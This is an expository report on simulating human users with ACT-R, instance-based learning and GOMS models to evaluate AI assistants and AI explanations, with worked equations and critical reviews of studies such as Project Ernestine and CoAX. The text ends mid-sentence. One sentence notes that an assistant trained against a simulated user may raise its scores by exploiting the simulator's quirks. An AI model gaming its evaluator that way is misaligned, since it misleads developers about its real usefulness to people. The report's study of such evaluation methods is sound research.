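# Using cognitive architecture models as simulated humans to evaluate AI assistants

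## What simulated humans are and how ACT-R and instance-based learning produce them

A simulated human is a program that takes a person's place when researchers test or train an AI system. It receives the same input the person would, such as a screen, a question or a piece of advice, and returns what the person might do next, such as click, answer or refuse. Some simulated humans are language models instructed to play a role. Others come from cognitive psychology, where researchers have spent half a century writing programs that remember, choose and make mistakes roughly as people do.

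Many of the psychologists' programs rest on a cognitive architecture, a general computational theory of the mind's fixed parts (memory, attention, the selection of actions) in which researchers can build models of many tasks. Psychologists most often use ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson and his collaborators have developed since the 1970s. Instance-based learning, or IBL, is a narrower theory that uses ACT-R's memory equations to explain how people make choices. According to IBL, people recall how similar situations turned out and pick what has worked.

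### Why simulate a person, and for what

AI assistants should be tested with people before release, but Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaEval*, describe real user studies as costly, slow and hard to scale. The traditional shortcut is to score an assistant against recorded conversations. Those recordings contain people's replies to some other system, so they can't show how a person would have replied to an answer that system never gave. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) describes simulation as a bridge between user studies and recordings. The simulated user responds to the assistant being tested, and no volunteers are needed.

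Simulation also gives the researcher control. A person who has used one version of an assistant brings memories of it to the next, whereas a simulated user can start from the same memories with each of ten versions. *SimLab* (2025), which presents a platform for testing conversational search and recommendation systems, lists this control among the method's main advantages. It also reports that many researchers distrust the results, in part because there are few ways to check a simulator against people. Direct comparisons of simulated and real users in interactive settings were still scarce when *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) appeared.

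A simulated human can fill several roles. A simulated user asks for help and then takes or ignores it, and a simulated student may or may not learn from a tutoring program. A simulated teammate works with an AI system toward a shared goal, a simulated adversary works against one, and a simulated rater scores a system's output. One program may combine roles. For example, some simulators hold a conversation with a recommender system and then grade it, while others leave the grading to a separate procedure.

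How accurate a simulated human must be depends heavily on what the researcher uses it for. Testing a finished assistant requires an accurate estimate, such as the share of users who will follow bad advice. Choosing between two designs only requires ranking them correctly, and a model that underestimates every user's working time by the same amount will still identify the faster design. Training an assistant requires the most accuracy, because the assistant changes in whatever direction the simulated person rewards. It may come to behave in ways that no real person has ever seen, and its scores may rise only because it has learned the simulator's quirks (simulator exploitation).

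Evaluating a simulated human therefore involves at least three questions: whether the model fits data that researchers have already collected, whether it predicts behaviour that played no part in building it, and whether an AI system chosen or trained with its help serves real people better. Success on one does not guarantee success on the next. A model can reproduce the results of a past experiment but fail to predict how people behave with a new assistant. It can also predict most choices correctly and still rank the worse design higher, if its few errors occur where the designs differ.

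### Other ways to simulate a person

Perhaps the simplest alternative to models of memory and choice is a rational agent with random error. The program calculates the best action from the payoffs but occasionally chooses another, less often when the mistake would reduce the payoff more. Such an agent needs few parameters and is easy to analyse, but its mistakes don't arise from past experience, as people's usually do. *Building Human-Like Artificial Agents* (Gonzalez, 2023) argues that designs which assume rational users perform worse when people with limited memory and attention use them. Cleotilde Gonzalez, a decision scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, is one of the originators of IBL and so has a stake in the matter, but the point does not depend on her theory, because a decision aid can prevent only the errors its designer anticipated.

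Other researchers use no theory and train a statistical model on recorded behaviour to output what people did in similar circumstances. This works when there are many recordings. The model is less informative when the assistant being tested differs from everything in the recordings, as new assistants usually do.

Language models extend the imitation approach to open conversation, and several assistant benchmarks now prompt them to play customers. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) instead trained models on the human side of conversations and found that they resembled real users more closely than assistants told to act like users.

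The simulated humans in this report are instead process models, which represent the mental steps behind a behaviour, so that changing what the simulated person has seen or remembers changes what it does. *CoAX* (2026), for instance, uses IBL to simulate people who read an AI system's explanations. A process model does not have to be part of a full cognitive architecture, and the best-known early success with this approach was not part of one.

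### Models that tried out interfaces

In the late 1980s New England Telephone considered buying new workstations for the operators who answered when a caller dialled 0. The new machine had a graphical display, filled the screen faster and saved keystrokes on most calls. A rough calculation based on these advantages predicted that working time would fall by almost 20%. Cutting one second from the average call was worth about $3 million a year to NYNEX, the parent company.

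*Project Ernestine* (Gray, John and Atwood, 1993) modelled telephone operators with GOMS, a technique that breaks a task into goals, elementary actions (such as reading a field or pressing a key), methods for combining those actions, and rules for selecting a method. Because telephone operators listen, talk, read and type at the same time, the researchers used a variant of GOMS that lays these activities out on a schedule chart and finds the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that determines how long the call lasts. A keystroke that the operator makes while the caller is still talking is not on that path, so removing it does not shorten the call.

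The researchers modeled the new workstation from the manufacturer's specifications alone, without ever watching an operator use it. Their models predicted that it would be 0.63 seconds per call slower than the old one, weighted by how often each kind of call occurs. Meanwhile, a four-month NYNEX field trial of 72,450 calls found it 0.65 seconds slower, a difference worth almost $2 million a year. The simulated operators had correctly predicted, against everyone's expectations, that the new design would slow real operators down.

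GOMS, though, only describes experts doing a routine task with few errors. Gray and colleagues dropped the first month of the trial from the comparison because the operators were still learning the new machine. People who work with an AI assistant are learning most of the time. They find out what it is good for, run into its mistakes, and change their habits, so a model of them needs a memory.

Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019) trace ACT-R to HAM, a 1973 simulation of human memory. Anderson's ACT theory of 1976 added knowledge of how to do things to HAM's knowledge of facts. ACT-R followed in 1993, with memory equations that Anderson derived by working out how an optimal memory would behave in the environment people live in. Around 2000, the architecture gained simulated eyes and hands, based largely on those of another architecture, EPIC. Models could then use the same software as human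 participants. Dario Salvucci, for example, gave ACT-R the knowledge needed to steer a simulated car, added the knowledge needed to dial a telephone, and used the combined model to predict how dialling disturbs driving.

The newest descendants mix the two traditions. In *COGENT*, Chi, Davies and colleagues (2026) built an ACT-R-inspired architecture to simulate people using desktop software. Its perception, memory, appraisal and action selection all run on a language model. They argue that a model simply prompted to act frustrated will write that it is frustrated, but nothing ties that statement to how soon it gives up. Their system stores frustration as a value that later steps read. In one demonstration, a simulated user that started out calm retried a report that would not open, while one that started out frustrated tried once and decided to ask for help. These are single runs, so they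 illustrate the mechanism but provide little evidence about people.

COGENT exactly matched 59.8% of 1,208 recorded human actions from 100 desktop tasks, a modest gain over the 53.7% matched by an agent that ran on the same language model with a prompt to behave like a user. An action that reached the same goal in a different way, such as using a shortcut where the person searched through the icons, did not count as a match. COGENT's internal states only partly matched people's. The pattern of relations among states such as effort and frustration resembled what 42 participants reported about themselves (a rank correlation of 0.86), but the strength of those relations and their links to behaviour were inaccurate.

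### How ACT-R works

ACT-R divides the mind into modules that run in parallel. Ritter and colleagues list four main ones: a visual module that identifies objects, a goal module that keeps track of the current intention, a declarative module that retrieves facts and experiences from memory, and a manual module that moves the hands. Each module passes its results through a buffer that holds one chunk at a time. A chunk is a record with labelled fields. A memory of a past suggestion might have the fields "task: spreadsheet", "action: accepted" and "result: good".

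Production rules coordinate the modules. Each rule pairs a condition on the buffers with an action. For example, if the screen shows a suggestion and the goal is to finish the report, a rule might search memory for an earlier suggestion of this kind. Rules can access the buffers but almost none of the processing inside the modules. In each cycle, which takes about 50 milliseconds of simulated time, the architecture finds the rules whose conditions hold, adds random noise to their utilities, and carries out the action of the rule with the highest total. A rule's utility depends on the rewards that followed its earlier uses, reduced according to how long they took to arrive.

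When an assistant shows a simulated user a suggestion, the visual module puts the text into its buffer. A rule then fires and starts a memory retrieval. The declarative module returns the most active matching chunk, and another rule clicks "accept" if the remembered result was good. Every step takes time, so the model predicts a response time as well as a click. Retrieval takes $F e^{-A}$ seconds, where $A$ is the chunk's activation, a measure of how easily the user recalls it, and $F$ is a scaling constant. Raising activation by one unit cuts retrieval time to about 37% of what it was.

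An ACT-R model learns as chunks gain activation with use and rules gain or lose utility. Two rules that often fire in succession can also merge into one, which is how the theory explains skills becoming automatic. Ritter and colleagues also note that, for the most part, ACT-R models do not learn to recognise new icons, do not get better at seeing and moving, and have no emotions. The architecture began with memory and is strongest there, so a simulated user built in ACT-R is more reliable when behaviour depends on what the person remembers of past advice than when it depends on annoyance or the wording of a reply.

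The architecture does nothing until a modeller supplies the rules and facts for a task, and a determined modeller can often write rules that reproduce the human data. *Cognitive Models and the Instance-Based Learning Tool* (2012) acknowledges that ACT-R modellers have considerable freedom in choosing parameters and mechanisms to fit people's behaviour, and presents IBL as a way to reduce that freedom. An IBL model uses one small, generic set of rules for every task and puts nearly all the learning into declarative memory, so the simulated person's strategy has to emerge from its experience.

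### The instance-based learning cycle

Gonzalez, Javier Lerch and Christian Lebiere introduced IBL in 2003 with a model of people running a simulated water purification plant under time pressure. The basic unit of IBL is the instance, a memory of a situation, the action taken in it, and the actual or expected outcome. The original description left much of the procedure informal. *SpeedyIBL* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2021) sets out the theory as an explicit algorithm, which this account follows.

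The cycle begins with recognition, in which the simulated person looks for stored instances that resemble the current situation. In the judgment step, it estimates the value of one option at a time. If similar instances exist, it blends their outcomes by averaging them, weighting each by its probability of recall. If none exist, it uses a rule of thumb or instances that the modeller added in advance to represent prior expectations. For a simulated user of a new assistant, those added instances are an assumption about first impressions, and they largely determine whether the user tries the assistant at all.

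In the choice step, the simulated person either examines more options or stops and takes the best one so far. In the feedback step, the program receives an outcome from the world, immediately or after a delay, and either stores it as an instance or uses it to correct the expected outcomes of earlier instances.

Three equations carry out the memory part of this. The notation below is that of DDM Lab's *Internals*, the documentation of PyIBL, a Python library for IBL models from Gonzalez's laboratory. The activation of instance $i$ at time $t$ is

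$$A_i(t) = \ln \sum_{t' \in T_i} (t-t')^{-d} \;+\; \mu \sum_j \omega_j\,(S_{ij}-1) \;+\; \sigma \xi_i$$

The first term covers recency and frequency. $T_i$ is the set of times at which the person had this experience, and each occurrence leaves a trace that shrinks as a power of its age. With the usual decay of $d = 0.5$, an occurrence contributes 1 to the sum after one step, 0.5 after four steps, and 0.1 after a hundred. Forgetting is therefore fast at first and then very slow, and each repetition adds to the sum.

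The middle term implements partial matching. $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the remembered and the present situation on feature $j$, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical, $\omega_j$ is the weight of that feature, and $\mu$ is the mismatch penalty. A perfect match leaves activation unchanged, and every dissimilarity lowers it. The last term adds noise. The program draws a new $\xi_i$ at each retrieval from a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution around zero, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. Two simulated people with identical histories can therefore act differently, as real people do.

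Activation then determines the probability of recall, in competition with the other instances of the same option:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{A_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{A_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ governs how sharply recall favours the most active instance. A low temperature lets the strongest memory dominate, and a high one spreads the weight more evenly. Blending gives the value of option $k$ from the remembered outcomes $u_i$:

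$$V_k = \sum_i P_i\,u_i$$

The simulated person chooses the option with the highest value. The model calculates each option's value as an expected value, but weights each outcome by the probability of remembering it rather than the probability of it happening.

According to DDM Lab's *Reference*, PyIBL sets decay to 0.5 and noise to 0.25 by default. The temperature defaults to the noise times $\sqrt{2}$, about 0.354, though modellers often set it to 1.

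### A worked example: whether to take the assistant's advice

Suppose a user has followed an assistant's advice three times, receiving a reward of 10 twice and 0 once, while working alone always yields 6. Suppose also that the noise is zero, the temperature is 1, and every past situation matches the present one perfectly.

Suppose the successes happened four steps and one step ago, and the failure two steps ago. The two successes share an outcome, so they form one instance, with activation $\ln(4^{-0.5} + 1^{-0.5}) = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. The failure has activation $\ln(2^{-0.5}) \approx -0.35$. At a temperature of 1, the exponential cancels the logarithm, so the probability of recalling success is $1.5/(1.5 + 0.707) \approx 0.680$. The blended value of advice is then $0.680 \times 10 + 0.320 \times 0 \approx 6.80$, which is more than 6, so the user accepts the advice.

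If the same three outcomes occur but the failure is the latest, the successes lie four and two steps back and the failure one step back. The successes contribute $0.5 + 0.707 = 1.207$ and the failure contributes 1. The probability of recalling success drops to 0.547, the advice is worth about 5.47, and the user refuses.

A person who kept a plain average would value the advice at 6.67 in both cases and accept it each time. A rational agent with random error would sometimes refuse, but equally often in both cases, because its errors don't depend on the order of outcomes. IBL predicts more refusals straight after a failure, which an experiment with real users could test.

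The user can also stop refusing the advice without learning anything new about the assistant. If the user works alone for a step, all three memories of the advice age, but the recent failure loses proportionally more strength than the older successes, so the value of the advice rises to 5.92. After another step alone it reaches 6.11, and the user tries the assistant again. A failure also counts for less if it happened on a different sort of task. With a similarity of 0.5 and a mismatch penalty of 1, the recent failure's trace shrinks to 0.607, the value of the advice rises to 6.66, and the user keeps using the assistant.

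The same arithmetic affects how IBL models treat rare events. Gonzalez reports a well-established finding that people who learn from experience act as if rare events were even rarer than they are. When an assistant rarely fails, its last failure is usually old and the memory trace weak, so an IBL user underestimates the risk of another failure, then overreacts for a while when one happens.

Technical settings can reverse these results. With PyIBL's default temperature of 0.354, recall favors the more active memory more strongly, so the advice just after the failure is worth 6.30 and the user accepts it, even though nothing about the person or the assistant has changed. A forecast of how many people will abandon an assistant after an error can therefore depend on the temperature, so it matters how that value was chosen.

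Noise makes the simulated user's decisions probabilistic. At a temperature of 1 and a noise of 0.25, the user accepts about 72% of the time when the failure is the older outcome and about 36% of the time when it has just happened.

### Model tracing

An IBL model that runs alone builds up its own history, which diverges from any particular person's. If the model refuses once where the person accepted, their memories differ from then on. This makes forecasts about one user unreliable, though it doesn't harm forecasts about a group.

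Model tracing corrects the mismatch between the model's experience and the person's. *Cognitive Models for Machine Theory of Mind* (Lebiere, Pirolli and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The program lets the model predict a decision, then overwrites the instance the model has just stored with what the person did and received, so the next prediction starts from the person's experience. The technique comes from tutoring software, which has long used it to keep a model of a student consistent with what the student does.

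In the example, the model refuses the advice right after the failure. Suppose the real user accepts it and earns 10. Without tracing, the model stores its own choice to work alone, values the advice at 5.92 on the next step, and predicts another refusal. With tracing, its memory holds successes five, three and one steps back and a failure two steps back, so it values the advice at 7.41 and predicts acceptance. Tracing changes the prediction without changing the model's parameters, which is why it can personalise a model after a handful of observations. The test of COGENT on recorded desktop tasks used a related method. After every prediction, the person's actual action determined the next screen, whether or not the model had predicted it.

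Tracing makes a model look better than an untraced run would, which is legitimate if the application supplies the same information. An assistant that observes its user can trace them, but a developer who wants to know how a thousand future users will react to an unreleased assistant has no users to trace yet.

### How researchers measure agreement with people

Most reports on ACT-R models compare averages. For example, a modeller computes the share of people who accept advice in each condition, repeats the calculation for many simulated runs, and reports either the correlation between the two sets of numbers or their average squared difference (mean squared error). Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024) examined 15 journal papers on ACT-R from the preceding two years in *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* and found that none went beyond such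 measures.

A simulated user who accepts advice 20 percentage points too often in every condition still correlates perfectly with real users, because correlation ignores constant differences. Mean squared error detects the difference, but its size depends on the units, and a few extreme observations can dominate it. Stocco and colleagues show one participant whose average response time is 18.4 seconds with a single outlying response and 10.9 seconds without it.

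They recommend likelihood, the probability that a model $m$ with parameter values $\theta$ gives to the data people actually produced. For a series of choices $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the usual form is

$$\log L = \sum_i \log P(x_i \mid m, \theta)$$

where the modeller updates the model's memory with the person's real choices along the way, much as in model tracing. Take two people from the advice example, one with the older failure who accepted and one with the fresh failure who refused. The noisy IBL model gives their choices probabilities of 0.72 and 0.64, or 0.46 together. A coin toss gives 0.25. The model earns credit for each choice it thought probable and pays heavily for any it thought nearly impossible, which an average would smooth over.

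An example from the same paper shows that a model can match a person's average behavior without reproducing the process behind it. Participants guessed whether a concealed number was above or below 5, and won or lost money on a schedule fixed in advance. The researchers ran an IBL-style model 5,000 times and tuned its decay and noise to one participant's overall tendency to repeat the previous guess, which it matched well. But when they separated guesses that followed wins from those that followed losses, they found that the participant repeated a guess more often after losing, the opposite of what a memory for success produces. Tuning the model to both repeat rates together raised the likelihood only from 0.007 to 0.028 and required a decay of 0.12, far from the customary 0.5.

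Project Ernestine's overall prediction was within two hundredths of a second, but its predicted durations were more than 20% off for the same eight of the fifteen call types on both workstations. The models used one scripted call per type, and an unusually long or short script pushed both predictions the same way, so much of the error canceled out in the predicted difference between workstations. Even so, the models got the direction of that difference wrong for three call types. NYNEX could accept these errors because it cared about the total, but the models would be too inaccurate for someone redesigning the screen for one type of call.

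All these measures can describe either fit, which is agreement with the data used to set the model's parameters, or prediction, which is agreement with people or conditions the modeller did not tune it on. A high likelihood on the tuning data shows only fit. The telephone models made predictions, because Gray and colleagues built them without the field data. IBL modellers often claim that their models predict too when they leave decay and noise at their defaults, and Lebiere and colleagues report that the particular values made little difference in their task. The claim has some merit, but the modeller still chooses which features of a situation go into an instance, how similarity is calculated, and what a newcomer expects. A modeller who makes those choices after seeing the data has fitted the model by hand.

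### What the theory leaves open

In her 2023 article, Gonzalez describes the IBL cycle step by step and calls recognition and feedback its least developed parts.

For recognition, most IBL models measure similarity as a weighted sum of linear distances on each feature. Gonzalez finds some evidence for this form but considers it far from established that people judge similarity this way across tasks, or that the weights stay constant as people gain experience. Experts attend to a few informative features, while novices search widely. A user makes this kind of judgment when deciding whether an assistant's mistake on a tax question counts against its advice on a contract. In the advice example, changing that one similarity reversed the choice.

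Simulations of judgment have stronger support, if the standard is matching people's decisions. Models with blending have done this in many tasks, from simple gambles to the control of complex systems. Almost all of that evidence compares the models' choices with people's, often as group averages. It does not show that people recalled the same instances as the model, with the same probabilities, and Gonzalez asks for tests of individuals that examine the process as well as the result.

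An open question about the choice step is when people stop looking for options. In other theories, people stop when an option meets a threshold for being good enough. In IBL, stopping emerges from experience. Simulated choices have resembled human ones in at least one sequential task, but Gonzalez leaves to future work whether this explanation holds more widely.

When a result follows a series of decisions, a person has to work out which ones deserve credit or blame for it. Some IBL models do this with temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method that passes credit backwards through the sequence a little at a time. These models have learned at rates similar to people's in several tasks, but Gonzalez describes the search for a humanlike mechanism as still at an early stage. Advice from an assistant often raises the same problem, because the user may receive it over twenty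 turns of conversation, follow only some of it, and see the consequences a week later.

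## Simulated readers of AI explanations

Some AI systems explain each prediction, for example with a chart of how much each fact about a loan applicant counted towards a refusal. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that designs these explanations, and its user studies have often been disappointing. *CoAX*, by Louth Bin Rawshan, Zhuoyu Wang and Brian Lim of the National University of Singapore, lists several experiments in which explanations failed to help people or made their decisions worse. It argues that the reasons usually given for these results, such as confusion or forgetfulness, are conjecture.

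CoAX is a simulated reader that looks at an explanation, recalls earlier cases and guesses what the AI will predict. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, had already called for more modelling of this kind, because evaluations that leave out human cognitive biases cannot replace people. CoAX takes its model of how people remember past cases from IBL, and also specifies which features of a case a person compares, a choice IBL leaves to the modeller.

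### The task and the explanations

A participant sees five attributes of a case and guesses which of two labels an AI system gives it, a task known as forward simulation. An answer is correct if it matches the AI's prediction, even when the AI is wrong. One version used red wines, described by vinegar taint, sulphur dioxide, pH, sulphates and alcohol. The AI sorted them by quality, but participants saw the labels only as Type 1 and Type 2. The other versions used census records from the Adult Income dataset and plots of woodland from the Forest Cover dataset.

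An attribution explanation gives each attribute a signed score for how far it pushed the AI towards or away from its prediction. An importance explanation keeps the supporting scores and sets the rest to zero. Suppose the AI predicts label 1, with alcohol scoring 0.5 in favour, sulphates 0.2 in favour and vinegar taint 0.3 against. The attribution chart shows all three bars, coloured by the label they support. The importance chart shows 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and the reader has to work out which label the bars support.

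Anyone who can see the attribution chart can roughly work out the answer by adding up the bars. A high score with the chart in view therefore shows that people can use the chart, but not that they understand the AI. The experiments also tested people with the explanation hidden, which is a harder test of what they had learned.

### From thinking aloud to formulas

To find out how people reason about these charts, the researchers asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud. Each student saw two of three conditions (no explanation, importance, attribution) in separate sessions of ten cases, and learned the AI's answer after every case. The researchers then turned the strategies they heard into programs that share one memory rule. The similarity between the present case $x$ and a remembered case $x'$ is

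$$S(x,x') = e^{-\alpha d(x,x') + A}, \qquad A = -\lambda \ln \Delta t$$

where $d$ is the distance between the cases, $\alpha$ is how sharply similarity falls with distance, $\Delta t$ is the time since the person saw the remembered case, and $\lambda$ is the decay, fixed at 0.5. The simulated reader forgets any case whose activation $A$ is below a threshold $\rho$. At a threshold of −1.5, that means everything older than about 20 units of time. The remaining cases vote for their labels:

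$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{x' \text{ with label } y} S(x,x')}{\sum_{x'} S(x,x')}$$

Students without an explanation tried to learn which attributes mattered in general and ignored the others. The model of this strategy, sensitive-features categorization, ranks attributes by how well they separate the remembered cases of the two labels:

$$t = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{\sqrt{v_1/n_1 + v_2/n_2}}$$

$m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of one attribute across the $n$ remembered cases of each label. The simulated reader keeps the top $k$ attributes and applies the memory rule to them.

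Importance explanations produced more varied behaviour. Some students looked at the attributes with the longest bars and tried to recall cases with similar values on them. This is salient-features categorization. It computes distance only over the $k$ attributes that the explanation marks as most important for the present case:

$$d(x,x') = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{r \in F_k}(x_r - x'_r)^2$$

Other students gave each bar a direction from memory (high alcohol usually means label 1, say) and added the bars up. For this strategy, attribution sum, the model retrieves cases with similar values of each attribute to guess its direction $y_r$, which is +1 or −1, and weights that by the importance score $a_r^+$:

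$$P(y=1) = \sigma\Big(\zeta \sum_r a_r^+ y_r\Big)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability, and $\zeta$ sets how decisively the reader acts on the total. In the wine example, with $\zeta = 2.8$, a reader who remembers that both alcohol and sulphates favour label 1 has a total of 0.7 and picks label 1 with probability 0.88. If the reader misremembers the direction of alcohol, the total is −0.3 and the probability falls to 0.30.

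A few students looked for patterns in the importance scores alone and ignored the attribute values. Importance categorization reproduces this mistake by putting the scores into the sensitive-features formula as if they were attribute values. Everyone who saw attributions settled on adding up the bars, which required no memory because the chart shows the directions. The researchers also included a random strategy, which picks each label half the time, for participants who were not trying.

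### How two remembered cases compete

Suppose a reader remembers just two cases and is comparing a new wine with them. One has label 1, lies at distance 0.2 and appeared four trials ago. The other has label 2, lies at distance 0.5 and appeared on the last trial. With an illustrative distance sensitivity of 2, their weights are

$$e^{-2 \times 0.2} \times 4^{-0.5} \approx 0.335, \qquad e^{-2 \times 0.5} \times 1^{-0.5} \approx 0.368$$

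The recent case narrowly wins although it is less similar, and the reader chooses label 2 with a probability of 52%.

The values fitted to real participants suggest that recency seldom matters this much. Average distance sensitivity was between 24 and 31, depending on the strategy. At 24, the closer case outweighs the recent one by about 670 to 1, so the reader almost always chooses label 1. These averages are rough. The paper reports standard deviations of 32 to 35 for this parameter, but values within the stated search range of 1 to 40 cannot have a standard deviation much above 20.

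### The study with 335 people

The researchers recruited 335 people online, after excluding another 165 with a comprehension check. Each participant worked with one dataset and one explanation condition for two sessions. A session had ten training cases with feedback, then 18 test cases with the explanation and 18 without it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for participants and for the virtual participants that CoAX generated later.

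| Condition | Adult Income: people / CoAX | Forest Cover: people / CoAX | Wine: people / CoAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, shown at test | 85.8 / 78.9 | 94.7 / 96.4 | 83.8 / 80.9 |
| Importance, shown at test | 80.1 / 77.4 | 61.7 / 64.6 | 65.4 / 65.8 |
| Attribution, hidden at test | 79.7 / 73.4 | 56.6 / 56.2 | 66.7 / 68.2 |
| Importance, hidden at test | 73.7 / 69.3 | 58.6 / 57.5 | 69.1 / 68.8 |
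| No explanation at any point | 68.4 / 60.5 | 58.0 / 55.8 | 61.3 / 64.8 |

Participants scored highest when they could see attributions. Once the attributions were gone, those who had trained with explanations still did better on Adult Income and Wine than those who had never seen one. On Forest Cover, however, they retained almost nothing, and their score fell from 94.7% to 56.6%.

To infer each person's strategy, the researchers fitted every candidate to the 18 answers in a session and kept the one with the best score. By this method, 37–39% of participants with importance charts added up the bars, and 22–35% ignored the chart and relied on sensitive features. The random strategy fitted 14.2% of participants best. The researchers did not ask these participants how they reasoned, so the percentages depend on the list of strategies being complete.

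### How closely CoAX matched them

The researchers compared CoAX with three machine-learning proxies: a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier (which copies the labels of the most similar cases) and a small neural network. Each proxy learned the AI's predictions from a participant's ten training cases, and the researchers tuned its settings to fit that participant's answers.

CoAX had the best likelihood in every condition. It gave people's actual answers a typical probability of 63% with no explanation, 68% with importance and 73% with attribution. The best proxy in each condition gave them 56%, 55% and 65%. But CoAX had more adjustable parameters and could switch strategies, and the researchers computed its likelihood on the same 18 answers they had fitted it to.

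The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for some of that flexibility. It doubles the negative log-likelihood and adds a penalty for each parameter, so lower is better. CoAX scores slightly better than the best proxy in the no-explanation condition (26.0 against 26.7) and with importance explanations (25.8 against 27.0). With attribution explanations, CoAX scores 25.7, which is worse than the neural network (21.3) and nearest neighbour (22.3). But the paper prints 25.7 in bold as the best result.

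The BIC figures printed for CoAX may be wrong. Each proxy's BIC can be calculated from its printed likelihood by assuming two parameters. The same calculation for CoAX with attribution, using the three parameters of the attribution-sum strategy, gives about 19.8, which would be the best BIC in the row. Random choice, which has no parameters, scores 25.0 on 18 choices. It was one of the candidates, so a procedure that always keeps the lowest BIC should average 25.0 or less, but all three averages printed for CoAX are higher. Until the researchers explain or correct the numbers, the BIC comparison is poor evidence for or against CoAX.

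The main result is a correlation of 98.8% between the average scores of real and virtual participants. The researchers estimated the virtual participants' parameters and strategy shares from the same real participants, so the correlation measures how well the model fits their data. Everyone completed two sessions, so the researchers could have tested prediction by using parameters from the first session to predict answers in the second.

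The correlation also doesn't show errors that matter to a designer. On Adult Income, CoAX scores 2.7 to 7.9 percentage points below people in all five conditions, and the averages in the table give a correlation nearer 96%. More importantly, when the charts were visible, people did 5.7 points better with attribution than with importance, while CoAX predicted a difference of 1.5 points. A team relying on CoAX would have picked the better chart but might have judged the improvement too small to pursue. On the other two datasets, where the gap was much larger, CoAX estimated it well.

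### Virtual experiments

The researchers then used CoAX to explore questions that would be expensive to study with people. They simulated 100 participants per condition on the wine and forest data and varied the number of training cases from 1 to 13, the number of attributes from 1 to 9, and the explanation method.

When the explanation was hidden, the simulated readers' accuracy rose with training and then levelled off, but it was high from the first case when attributions were visible. Additional attributes lowered accuracy when the explanation was hidden, lowered it less with importance charts, and raised it with attributions. Among the explanation methods, SHAP and LIME performed about equally well, though LIME was somewhat less helpful for attribution charts. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the attributes, while LIME approximates the AI near one case with a simple linear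 model. Input Gradients, which scores attributes by how sensitive the AI's output is to small changes in them, performed worst.

Nobody has yet tested these hypotheses on people, and some of them follow almost directly from the model's assumptions. A simulated reader with attributions in view adds up the bars without consulting memory, so training cannot improve its score. It also adds up every bar, however many there are, whereas a real person facing nine bars might look at two and guess. The researchers kept the mix of strategies they had estimated from people who saw five attributes, so the simulation cannot show whether people would change strategy as the charts grew.

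The researchers describe CoAX as a tool for forming preliminary hypotheses and say that firm conclusions still require real user studies. They say its strategies should come from the kind of people who will use the explanations, since developers may not think like them. They also note that forward simulation does not measure satisfaction, trust or other uses of an explanation. They warn that designers could cause harm by optimising for the forward simulation score alone, but they also suggest training explanation methods against a neural network that imitates CoAX.

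### Rules, weights and the cost of thinking

In CoAX, researchers have to supply the share of people who use each strategy, but a companion model called CoXAM chooses strategies itself. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) applied CoXAM to two kinds of explanation that describe an AI's behaviour as a whole. The first lists a weight for each attribute, and the reader multiplies each weight by the attribute's value and adds up the results. The second is a decision tree of if-then rules.

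A think-aloud study with 24 students yielded seven strategies, three for guessing the AI's prediction and four for changing one attribute to reverse it. CoXAM assigns each strategy a value

$$V = U - \gamma\, E[T]$$

where $U$ is the probability of success, $E[T]$ is the expected time, and $\gamma$ is how much the person minds spending time. A neural network learns by trial and error which strategy has the highest value. This explains why someone might use a less accurate method: for wine, CoXAM preferred tracing the tree to a slightly more accurate strategy based on weights, because tracing took 9.1 seconds instead of 11.1. The modellers set the underlying times for reading and arithmetic from earlier research and did not try to match participants' response times, so such a small difference may not be reliable.

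Unlike CoAX, the model uses ACT-R's retrieval of individual facts. To apply a remembered tree, the simulated reader has to recall the first attribute, its threshold, the branch to follow and then the next attribute, and can fail at any step. The 340 participants in the main study had the same difficulty. In the mushroom task, people who had studied rules correctly guessed 78.7% of the AI's predictions with the tree in view but only 63.9% from memory. People who had studied weights did about equally well with or without the weights in view.

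CoXAM's average accuracies correlated at 0.91 with people's across 12 conditions, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. For changing the AI's prediction, the correlation was 0.72 and the typical error 5.5 points. The researchers had again fitted the parameters to the same participants. For guessing the AI's prediction, CoXAM had a better likelihood than the simpler proxies, although a plain decision tree had a better BIC for people who learned the mushroom rules (47.1 against 52.5, where lower is better). The comprehension check excluded 300 people, almost as many as took part in the study, so CoXAM represents readers who understood the charts to begin with.

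### Simulations that leave out the psychology

Researchers who only want to rule out useless explanations may not need a model of memory. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes training machine-learning models to answer the questions in a user study from the information participants would see. If a model learns nothing useful from an explanation, people probably won't either. In one task, the trained model had to predict whether the AI's output would rise if one attribute increased. It was 99.7% accurate with LIME and at most 65% accurate with the alternatives. People were 69.4% accurate with LIME and performed near chance with the rest.

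The method identified the right explanation but overestimated its benefit, because the trained model uses all the available information. Chen and colleagues therefore advise against using the model's accuracy to predict human accuracy.

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a more realistic case, an earlier experiment in which three kinds of explanation had failed to improve professional fraud analysts' decisions. The simulation also found no significant benefit. This agreement is weak evidence for the method, since a simulation too noisy to detect any difference would have produced the same result. The simulated analysts were no better overall than the fraud model's own risk score at predicting which transactions the real analysts would call fraudulent.

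Language models are the newest alternative. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, had 14 of them stand in for participants in adaptations of five published studies, on matters such as film recommendations and rejected loan applications. They asked only whether a language model ranked explanations in the same order as people. A simulated person can be quite inaccurate and still do this, provided that

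$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

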